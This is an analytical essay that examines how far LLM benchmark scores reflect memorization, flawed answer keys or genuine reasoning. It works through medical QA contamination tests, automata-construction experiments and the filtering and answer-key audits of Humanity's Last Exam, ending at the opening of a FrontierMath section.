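The answer keys are less reliable. The full study, which also included PubMedQA, had 3,076 questions. All 12 models missed the same 107, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. No doctor has confirmed these judgements, but removing every question the review flagged, including some that not every model missed, raised each model's score by only two to three points.

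### Reconstructing a hidden question

High scores could also come from contamination, because the exams are public and models memorize medical text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models with extra medical training reproduced more of their training text than the general models they were built from.

Few companies disclose their training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tried an indirect test. They showed each model only the four options and had it write the question that went with them. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

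They next split the questions separately for each model, into those it could reconstruct and those it couldn't, and compared its accuracy on the two groups. These are the averages across the 12 models:

| | Reconstructed | Not reconstructed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

To check whether the gap might be a chance result, they used a paired *t*-test. It takes the gap *d* for each model, so that every model is compared only with itself, and divides the average gap by its standard error:

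*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *d̄* is the average gap, *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps and *n* is the number of models. With options, *d̄* is 7.4, *s* is about 2.7 and *n* is 12, which gives a *t* of about 9.4. Without options, *t* is 15.3. If there were no real difference, *t* values this large would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

The test shows that the gap is consistent across models, but not that memory causes it, because the reconstructed questions may simply be easier or more typical. For example, all four options in the heparin item are antidotes, so a model could easily write "Which drug reverses heparin?" without having seen the original, and a model that has learned which drugs these antidotes reverse would also answer correctly.

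Nananukul and Kejriwal examined this explanation in their supplementary material, and the results support it. They compared models on the same question. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were only 1.07 times as high for models that could reconstruct the question as for those that could not, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The 7.4-point gap therefore reflects differences between questions. This comparison could still miss contamination that all the models share, since a question that every model had memorized would give none of them an advantage.

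They also had two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that must have come from memory. This check is fairly weak because the instructions had told models not to invent patient details. In a stronger check, models received the first half of each of 180 questions and tried to complete it word for word. Near-exact completions were rare, and naming the benchmark barely helped (10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without).

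The doubling of the gap without options also has a simpler explanation. Accuracy is closer to 100% with options, which leaves less room for a difference in percentage points. The odds of a correct answer are about 1.8 times as high for reconstructed questions as for the others in both cases (7.6 versus 4.3 with options, and 1.7 versus 0.94 without).

Even if memory explained the gap, it would affect the overall score only slightly. Models scored 81.0% on the questions they could not reconstruct, almost as high as their 82.3% on all questions.

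### Rewording the questions

If a model has memorized a question's wording, its accuracy should fall when the question is reworded to require the same knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tests this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, including anatomy and medical genetics.

They first searched the web for 513 of its questions, nine per subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. 13.8% of the questions met this definition. The rate for anatomy was 56%, but that is only five of nine questions. A page found on the web also may never have been in a model's training data.

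Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added three to five points to scores, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, and they report no comparison of accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

For the rewording experiment, GPT-4o produced two versions of 100 other MMLU questions, one paraphrased and one with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy across six models was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

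Indirect wording can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original. An indirect version of the heparin item might ask for the antidote to "the blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines", and the model would first have to recall that this is heparin. The paraphrases are a fairer test if GPT-4o preserved the meaning and left each question with one correct answer. Rewording new, unpublished questions in the same way would be a useful control. If accuracy fell as much on those, memorized wording could not explain the drop.

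These numbers are not very reliable. The average score on the original questions is 66.0% in the breakdown by subject but 61.5% in the breakdown by model. Using the higher average would increase the larger drop from 7.0 points to 11.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the software may have failed to read its answers properly.

In their last experiment, they hid either a wrong option or one word of each question and had the models fill the gap. On average, 72.5% of questions showed what they call memorization signals, meaning that the model reproduced at least half of the words in the hidden option or supplied the exact missing word.

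Comparing the models with picking a word at random greatly overstates the evidence for memorization, because a random pick would almost never succeed. Language models learn by predicting words from context, so a model could complete "Which drug ___ the effects of heparin?" with "reverses" without having seen the question before. A better comparison would be how often the same models correctly fill such gaps in questions written after their training ended.

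## Automata problems: models that know the rules and fail new cases

A patient case can draw on almost any part of medicine, so nobody can check in advance that a model can recall every fact the case requires. Automata problems require only a few definitions. Researchers can test separately whether a model can recall them, and can use a computer to generate as many new problems as they want.

A deterministic finite automaton is an imaginary machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It has a fixed set of states, and its only memory is the state it is in. This one accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

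| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

On the string 1011, the automaton goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd on the 0, returns to Even and ends in Odd. It therefore rejects the string, which has three 1s.

To solve a construction problem, a model must build an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that fit a description. The description may be a sentence or a regular expression, a notation in which `a|b` means "a or b" and a star means "any number of times, including none". For example, `b(a|b)*ab` describes the strings of a's and b's that start with b and end with ab.

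### Testing the facts first

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) gave three sets of questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The first set has 50 questions about definitions and basic properties of automata and regular expressions. The second has 90 construction problems from textbooks and university courses, all with solutions available online. The third has 180 new construction problems.

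The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining conditions that rarely appear together. One involves strings that start with aba and end with bab, or the reverse. They searched textbooks, code repositories and the top 100 Google results to check that these problems were new.

They generated the other 120 from random automata with five to eight states. These were nondeterministic, meaning that a state can offer several next states for the same symbol. To turn each automaton into a regular expression, they wrote an equation for every state, describing the strings that lead to it. In their worked example, the start state *q*₀ covers the empty string ε and any string that already leads to *q*₀ followed by b:

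*q*₀ = ε + *q*₀b

Here the plus sign means "or". Arden's theorem says that an equation of the form *R* = *Q* + *RP* has the solution *R* = *QP*\*, as long as *P* does not include the empty string. With *Q* = ε and *P* = b, the start state's strings are b\*. Substituting this into the other equations removes the states one by one and leaves an expression in a and b alone:

`b*a(a|ba)*bb(a|b)* | b*bb*a(a|b)*`

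A standard procedure converts the same random automaton into a deterministic one, which becomes the answer key.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Published problems | 84.2% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| New problems | 20.67% | 29.33% | 59.12% |

The models' perfect scores on the 50 knowledge questions make missing facts an unlikely explanation for their later failures, because a model with a 6% chance of missing each question would get all 50 right only about 5% of the time. The models could state what a star means, so when they mishandled one inside a longer expression, they had failed to apply that fact.

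The knowledge questions don't cover all the knowledge the problems require, though. One handwritten problem requires an automaton that accepts the moves of the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, so it also tests knowledge of chess.

None of the six construction scores in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, and this discrepancy is unexplained. Two of the scores, 20.67% and 29.33%, would fit 31 and 44 out of 150, so the totals may not include every problem.

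### Other prompts, hints and errors

The table gives results for direct prompting, in which the model receives the problem and returns only the automaton. Shelat and colleagues also tried a "chain-of-thought" prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step. Every model did worse with this prompt. GPT-5.1 scored 16.67%, Gemini 23.33% and Grok 51.90%. But the prompt told models to reason "internally" and not to write any reasoning down, so it didn't test chain of thought in the usual sense.

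A third approach prompted the models to build the automaton using four different methods. Gemini's score rose to 54.00% and GPT-5.1's to 24.10%, while Grok often ran out of time. The software made a separate request for each method, so part of the gain may come from having four tries.

When a model failed under direct prompting, the researchers gave it up to three hints. The first listed strings that its automaton had wrongly accepted or rejected, the second identified the kind of step that was wrong, and the third described the error itself. The models had solved all the easy problems by the third hint. Grok still failed 39% of the hard problems it had initially gotten wrong, compared with 45% for Gemini and 54% for GPT-5.1.

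Shelat and colleagues take this as a limit on self-correction. However, they sent each hint in a new request that did not include the model's earlier automaton. The model therefore could not correct that automaton and had to build a new one from the problem and the hint.

They sort the errors into six types:

- ignoring what a star allows
- miscalculating which strings can still follow after each symbol
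- starting from a faulty automaton before simplifying it
- accepting strings outside the set
- handling each part of an expression correctly but not the parts joined together
- adding redundant or unreachable states

Some of these errors are small. A model read `a*(a|b)(a|b)*a` as "ends with a", which is right for every string except the single letter a, because the expression requires at least two symbols. Other errors are more basic. For `b(a|b)*ab`, whose automaton needs only five states, one answer accepted strings ending in ba instead of ab.

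### New problems that were also larger

Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks mostly reflects memorization. They argue that these automata are so simple that failures "cannot be attributed to problem complexity or ambiguous specifications". Their examples cast doubt on both parts of that claim.

All three models solved a published problem but failed a new one. The published problem concerns strings whose third-last symbol is a. An automaton that recognizes them must track the last three symbols, each a or b, so it needs 2³ = 8 states. The new problem moves the condition to the fourth-last symbol, which alone requires 2⁴ = 16 states, and adds a second condition.

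The same is true of much of the new set. The researchers rate 65 of the 180 problems as medium and 74 as hard, and say the hard generated ones need at least 13 states. Typical published problems are much smaller, such as "ends with ab", which needs three states, and "an even number of a's", which needs two.

Size alone could produce a large drop in accuracy. With two symbols, an automaton with three states has six transitions (one for each combination of state and symbol), and one with 16 states has 32. As with the list of parcels, more steps mean more chances for error. A model that got each transition right 98% of the time would get the whole smaller automaton right 89% of the time and the larger one 52% of the time, even if both problems were equally new to it.

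The published totals don't rule this out. GPT-5.1's 20.67% is about 37 problems, fewer than the 41 that the researchers rate as easy. Grok's 59.12% is about 106, the number of easy and medium problems combined. The hint results include some easy problems that the models failed, but Shelat and colleagues don't report how many.

A long regular expression can also be equivalent to a small automaton. The expression derived above with Arden's theorem describes strings that start with b and contain an a, or start with a and contain bb, and five states are enough to recognize them. A model that fails this problem may have misread the expression, and might still be able to build the automaton from a description in words.

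### Ambiguous wording

The new problem about the fourth-last symbol also requires that "the substring 'bb' does not appear before any 'a'". The researchers mean that no a may come anywhere after bb. But "before any a" can also mean "before the first a", and this second reading fits the automata all three models built, which reject bb only at the start of a string. Grok's automaton has 29 states, and all 58 of its transitions are correct on that reading. It tracks the last four symbols correctly, so it is poor evidence that Grok couldn't handle the combination of conditions.

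Other handwritten problems are loose too. One defines fruit-juice flavours as combinations of syrups without saying whether the order of the syrups matters.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole drop, because the 120 generated problems use regular expressions, which have an exact meaning. If all 60 handwritten problems were broken and no answer to them earned a point, the success rates on the generated problems would be about 31% for GPT-5.1, 44% for Gemini and 89% for Grok. GPT-5.1 and Gemini would still be far below their scores on published problems. Grok's drop would disappear, but it is very unlikely that every handwritten problem was broken.

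Researchers can screen for ambiguity before testing anyone. *LLM-FSM* (2026), a benchmark of similar machines, keeps a description only if a model rebuilds an equivalent machine from it. Researchers can also allow for ambiguity when marking. *NILE* (Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues, 2026) studied students' descriptions of sets of strings and counted a description as correct if any plausible reading matched the intended set. Under the same rule, an automaton that fits the reading "before the first a" would earn the point.

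### Whether the marking accepts every correct automaton

Shelat and colleagues checked each automaton by running it on every string of up to six symbols and on 2,000 random strings of up to 15. Comparing it with the answer key state by state would be unfair, because automata can accept the same strings even if their states differ in name or number.

But at least two members of the research team also had to confirm that an answer's states had a meaningful interpretation. The researchers say they did not require the smallest possible automaton, yet they also write that redundant or unreachable states "further invalidate the answer". An unreachable state doesn't affect which strings an automaton accepts, so if reviewers rejected answers only for having one, they marked correct automata as wrong.

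The string test can also pass a wrong automaton. If two automata with *m* and *n* states differ, they differ on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols. For two automata with 13 states each, the shortest such string could have 24 symbols, but the test stopped at 15. An exact check was possible because the researchers had a correct automaton to compare against.

### A matched comparison

To test whether familiarity matters, researchers could pair each published problem with a new one whose smallest automaton has the same number of states and whose description has the same form and about the same length. Every problem would have one clear reading, and researchers would grade every answer with an exact equivalence check. If models still did worse on the new problem in most pairs, familiarity would be the likely cause.

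*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on new problems based on random three-state automata. The language models did worse than n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the few before it. So models of that period struggled with small, unfamiliar automata too. But the tasks involved recognizing and producing strings, and the paper doesn't compare published construction problems with new ones.

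### Stronger models and written reasoning

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the 180 problems since the experiment came out in January 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which asked models to design circuits that satisfy a specification written in formal logic. Like automata, these circuits have a finite number of states. A program called a model checker either proves a circuit correct or produces a counterexample, so any correct design counts.

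GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems (88%) at its highest reasoning setting, while the best specialized program solved 1,297. When the model received counterexamples and could try twice more, its total rose to 1,467. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 123 (8%).

In the automata experiment, Shelat and colleagues enabled no optional reasoning modes and limited each response to 4,000 tokens and two minutes. GPT-5.1's score of 20.67% may therefore reflect the lack of written steps more than the unfamiliarity of the problems. *Natural Synthesis* can't show whether models memorized its problems, because they come from a public competition. The researchers removed names and comments, but a model could still have seen the problems in training.

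Current models still make mistakes when tracking a machine's state, a simpler task than building the machine. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models the complete rules of an automaton and asked several questions about what happens when it runs. On the simplest class of problems, GPT-5 answered 57% of the questions correctly but got every question right on only 25% of the problems.

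Some of those failures may come from flawed problems. A sample problem from one of the harder classes gives two different transitions for the same state and symbol, with no indication of when each applies.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) tested leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models on sequences of updates to variables. The models did well when each update set a variable to a new value. They did worse when the new value depended on the old one, as it does when an automaton switches between Even and Odd, and their accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer.

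### Invented languages

The automata scores are some evidence against pure recall. A randomly guessed automaton would almost never be correct, so if the problems were new, Grok must have worked out many of its answers.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in language to test the claim that models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. They described invented languages to five model setups, including GPT-4o, without giving examples of correct output. Memorized vocabulary was little help because the rules called for letter pairs that are rare in English, irrelevant extra verbs or unfamiliar symbols.

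In one test, the prompt listed rare letter pairs and told the model to write a story in a language built from them. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. The listed pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical invented-language story and 0.2% in its typical English one. GPT-4o was following the instruction, since merely copying from the prompt would have produced similar shares in both.

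Some models also translated sentences exactly as in the answer key, even when the answer shared no characters with the prompt. The results were uneven, and the Llama model, which was not trained to follow instructions, showed the weakest effects.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow a rule whose results they have never seen. They count a consistent shift towards the rule as evidence, but a model gets no credit for an automaton problem if it gets a single transition wrong. A model with a partial ability to apply new rules could therefore pass their test and still fail most automaton problems.

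## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

Shelat and colleagues wrote their automata problems before finding out how models did on them. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, includes only questions that models had already failed. Its organizers tried every question on several models before an expert reviewed it. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025.

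Researchers often use the exam to test reasoning. *ReThinker* (2026), which presents a system for answering scientific questions, describes it as requiring "multi-step causal reasoning". Scale AI claims that the exam, which gives a single score, tests both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

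*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of that paper, describes the filter. The organizers' software gave each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also gave questions without images to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess.

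| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Logged attempts to submit a question | More than 70,000 |
| Questions that stumped the models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates left after expert review and revision | About 6,000 |
| Questions in the public exam | 2,500 |

The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed. In the first round, one to three of them read each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organizers and reviewers chose the best questions and held some back as a private set. But reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, according to Phan and colleagues.

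The rules require questions to be "precise, unambiguous, solvable and non-searchable". They also allow very specific topics, such as "precise historical details, trivia and local customs". A fact can be hard to find online because almost nobody has written about it, so a non-searchable question doesn't necessarily require reasoning.

Two published examples differ in how much they depend on recall. One describes a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports. A model that doesn't know the anatomy has little to reason from. The other defines a random process on a network, step by step, and asks for which of five classes of network the process always ends up equally likely to be in any of its states. This question supplies the definitions, and answering it is mostly derivation, though knowing standard theorems about such processes helps.

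### Scores at launch and in 2026

| Model | Score | Used in the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.3% | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 55.5% | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | No |

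The two highest scores come from different testers, so the small gap between them means little. The score for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a summary of Anthropic's model card, the document that accompanies a new model, and the score for Claude Fable 5 comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Some of the answers counted in Fable 5's score came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters can pass flagged questions to it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on science questions, including some from this exam. If Opus 4.8 is worse at these questions, the 55.5% score understates what Fable 5 can do.

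The later models were also built after the questions became public, so contamination may have raised some scores. The organizers keep the private set partly to check for this.

### How the filter lowered the scores

The organizers acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". A University of Sydney article (2026) describes the exam as a test of what current AI systems cannot do.

The filter stopped about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or roughly four in five. So the models together could answer most of what contributors tried on them, even though the contributors wanted them to fail. Each model's own share may have been lower, because one correct model was usually enough to stop a question, and a contributor could try the same question several times. Still, GPT-4o's 2.7% is clearly not the share of expert questions it could answer.

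The weakest models score so low that the filter is needed to explain their results. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. Someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less. The filter favours multiple-choice questions with a wrong option that models are especially likely to choose, so a model can do worse than chance on them.

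o1 scored 8.0% on questions it had already failed because models don't always give the same answer twice. If o1 answers a question correctly half the time, it could fail the one attempt used to select questions and might then succeed on the finished exam. For this reason, "Humanity's Last Exam" warns against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

The filter also makes models look overconfident. The organizers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0% to 100%, then calculated its calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4o's was 89%. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A filter that keeps only the questions it got wrong leaves 100 on which it was 90% sure and had no correct answers. GPT-4o may well be overconfident in general, but its results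 on this exam can't show by how much.

Later models were not used to filter the questions, so the filter did not push their scores towards zero as directly. But the organizers removed nearly every question that the models of 2024 could answer, so a score of 55% doesn't mean that a model fails 45% of graduate-level questions in general.

### How the filter multiplies wrong answer keys

Models nearly always fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so the filter keeps almost all of those questions while removing most of the sound ones.

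The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose contributors submit 70,000 questions and 5% of them, or 3,500, have wrong keys. The models fail all 3,500. Since 13,000 questions pass in total, the other 9,500 must be sound. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is then:

3,500 / 13,000 = 27%

The filter has raised the share from 5% to 27% without anyone adding an error. More generally, let *e* be the share of submissions with wrong keys, *f* the chance that such a question passes, and *r* the share of all submissions that pass. The share of wrong keys after the filter is:

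*w* = *ef* / *r*

Here *e* is 0.05, *f* is 1 and *r* is 13,000/70,000, or about 18.6%.

The 5% error rate among submissions is an invented figure. The calculation also assumes that models fail every question with a wrong answer key, which is slightly too pessimistic. The weakest assumption is that all 70,000 attempts were different questions. A contributor whose question failed could reword it and try again, so there were probably fewer different questions. The table shows how much this changes the result.

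| Wrong keys before the filter | After it, with one attempt per question | After it, with two attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 54% | 27% |

Repeated attempts could also create errors, because a contributor who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may make it ambiguous instead of harder.

Expert review came after the filter and should have removed some of the wrong keys. If reviewers had kept questions with wrong keys half as often as sound ones, the 27% would have fallen to about 16%. Getting back to 5% would have required keeping questions with wrong keys only about a seventh as often as sound ones. That would have been hard, since reviewers could skip any check that took more than five minutes.

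The problem gets worse as models improve. If models could solve almost every sound question, *r* would be barely larger than *e*, and nearly all the questions that passed the filter would have wrong answer keys.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. Its experts examined the written solutions as well as the answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

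One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, a synthetic element, so a model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, is marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. Scientific papers that list the noble gases in terrestrial matter also leave it out.

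FutureHouse considered this to be trivia and blamed the exam's incentives. Contributors had to find questions that models would fail, and one way to do that was to write trick questions.

Another question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen eating. The listed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found good evidence that related insects eat nectar, but none that snakeflies do. The question writer's solution cites several papers, so the listed answer may still be right. Either way, failing this question reveals little about a model's reasoning.

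The organizers replied with their own estimates. Before release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to work through samples of 200 questions in full, in two rounds. When a student flagged an error, the organizers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After fixing the kinds of errors found in the first round, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public exam. With samples this size, chance alone could move that figure by about five percentage points either way.

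In a new review, experts flagged about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. This rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organizers say is close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that several experts are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

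These points are reasonable and explain part of the difference. One weakness of the discussions is that question writers have a reason to defend their own questions. And if an answer comes from unpublished experiments, a model can't look it up and an outside expert can't easily check it, so it's hard to tell whether the model lacked a fact or the answer key is wrong.

The gap between 29% and 25% may not be real. A 95% margin of 3.7 points requires about 580 questions by the usual formula, but the whole exam has only about 450 in these subjects. Unless FutureHouse adjusted for the small size of the set, its margin should be wider.

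Even the organizers' lowest estimate is five times the 3% that Wei and colleagues found for SimpleQA. SimpleQA's selection rule was looser, and its short factual answers are much easier to check.

### Rechecking the whole exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several leading models also tried each question up to eight times, to find where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. A second group of experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

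In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and another group chose among the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or because checking them would have required unusual assumptions or knowledge the team lacked.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect the marking, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were corrected. For their tests, Zhai and colleagues counted a question as revised only if its wording or answer had changed. They ran each model five times on the text-only questions and averaged the results.

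| Model | All questions, corrected | Gain in points | Revised questions, corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 7.8 | 48.9% | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 7.9 | 50.2% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 10.0 | 52.5% | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.8% | 8.8 | 48.2% | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 38.2% | 8.2 | 48.5% | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.4% | 11.5 | 47.5% | 39.6 |
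| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29.0% | 9.1 | 43.1% | 34.8 |

The decimals may be unreliable. The paper gives slightly different gains in its text, and it lists identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which may be a copying error.

The two gains give an estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect the score. If accuracy stayed the same on the unrevised questions, the revised share of the exam equals the overall gain divided by the gain on revised questions. For GPT-5.2, that is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. The share is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only corrected notation, but the uncertain questions may contain further errors.

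The corrections also made models look less overconfident. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Many of its confident, correct answers had counted as mistakes under the faulty answer keys.

### Whether the repairs favoured the models

Models helped with the repairs, which could have biased the new answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. In one published prompt, a model is given the question, the old key and other models' earlier answers, and is told to produce the correct answer. In another, a model chooses among three candidate repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made every final decision and treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. But experts may find an answer harder to reject after seeing several models agree on it.

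The authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the table shows no sign of a bias towards Qwen, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its competitors. A bias towards models in general would not show up in this comparison, because it would raise every model's score.

Some corrections to the answer key are clearly right. One mathematical question asked for a general formula, and the original answer did not match direct calculation for small cases. Anyone with the relevant training can confirm the new answer.

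Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question asks what fraction of the words the second model should accept if both are the same model. The old answer was "less than 1", because rounding differences on real hardware occasionally make the two disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the question's author may have meant the rate engineers see in practice, and the organizers wanted questions based on hands-on experience. If so, the repair replaced a practical insight with the textbook answer, which a model is more likely to give.

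Assuming a quarter of the questions were repaired, models did much better on those than on the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the repaired questions and about 40% on the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 43% and 24%.

Answer keys biased towards the models' answers would produce this pattern, but so would the original filter. Sound questions passed the filter only if they were hard for the models, but an easy question could pass if its key was wrong, because correct answers were marked wrong. Models would then do well on that question once its key was corrected. The unrevised group also includes uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong keys that lower scores.

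A blind check could distinguish between these explanations. Experts would solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old or new answer key or any model's answers. If their answers usually matched the new key, the repairs would be sound and the filter would be the better explanation.

### What was still hard

If the repairs are correct, fixing the exam closed only 11% to 15% of each model's gap to a perfect score. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the seven models, still failed more than half of the questions. Wrong answer keys among the 689 uncertain questions could explain more of the gap, but even if Gemini had answered them all correctly and been marked wrong each time, it would still have failed many other questions.

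Nobody appears to have measured how many of these failures came from missing specialist facts. The mix of subjects suggests that missing facts do not explain all of them. *ReThinker* counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 without images, or 45%. Many mathematics questions can include their definitions, as the one about the random process does, although some also depend on a theorem few people know.

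With web search and the ability to run code, Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 56.8% to 64.7%. The testers blocked known pages about the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from one. The tools eliminated about 18% of the model's failures, compared with the 84% that search eliminated for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

That small gain is weak evidence that the model already had the facts, because the organizers had removed many of the questions on which search would help most. After the release, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, checked these by hand, and dropped any whose answers were easy to find online. A search tends to miss the facts that remain, including results that contributors never published.

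The effect of longer reasoning is some evidence that the exam measures more than recall. The Nature version of the exam paper shows accuracy rising with response length up to about 16,000 tokens, then falling. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro stopped improving at around 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If the exam tested only recall, its scores would probably level off early too. But the organizers sorted finished responses by length instead of giving models different limits on the same questions. Response length may partly reflect the kind of question, and the fall after 16,000 tokens may only mean that models write most on the questions they can't solve.

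The corrected questions are also a poor guide to the exam's trivia. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers reliably. They classified most of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check as uncertain. Historical details and local customs are more likely to appear in humanities questions, so the exam's most obscure facts may also be among the hardest to verify.

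Researchers could measure how much missing facts matter by adding the facts to the prompt, as they would for the parcel item. They could take the specialist facts from the written solution that came with each question. The hummingbird question would then test nothing, because its only missing fact is the answer. The question about the random process would still require the model to do the derivation. The researchers would first have to check the solutions, because among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept unchanged, more solutions were faulty than sound.

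## FrontierMath: research mathematics with checkable answers

Humanity's Last Exam combines questions that depend on obscure facts and questions that depend on long derivations into one score. FrontierMath contains only mathematics, and the mathematicians who wrote most of its problems also rated how much knowledge, creativity and careful execution each one requires. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. At the time, leading models solved less than 2% of it, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. By September 2026, the best model had solved nearly all of the hardest part.

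### Design

The original set had 350 problems, all new. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300 of them, from advanced undergraduate to early research level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in mid-2025, held 50 research problems. Epoch AI has published only twelve problems and normally scores models on the rest.

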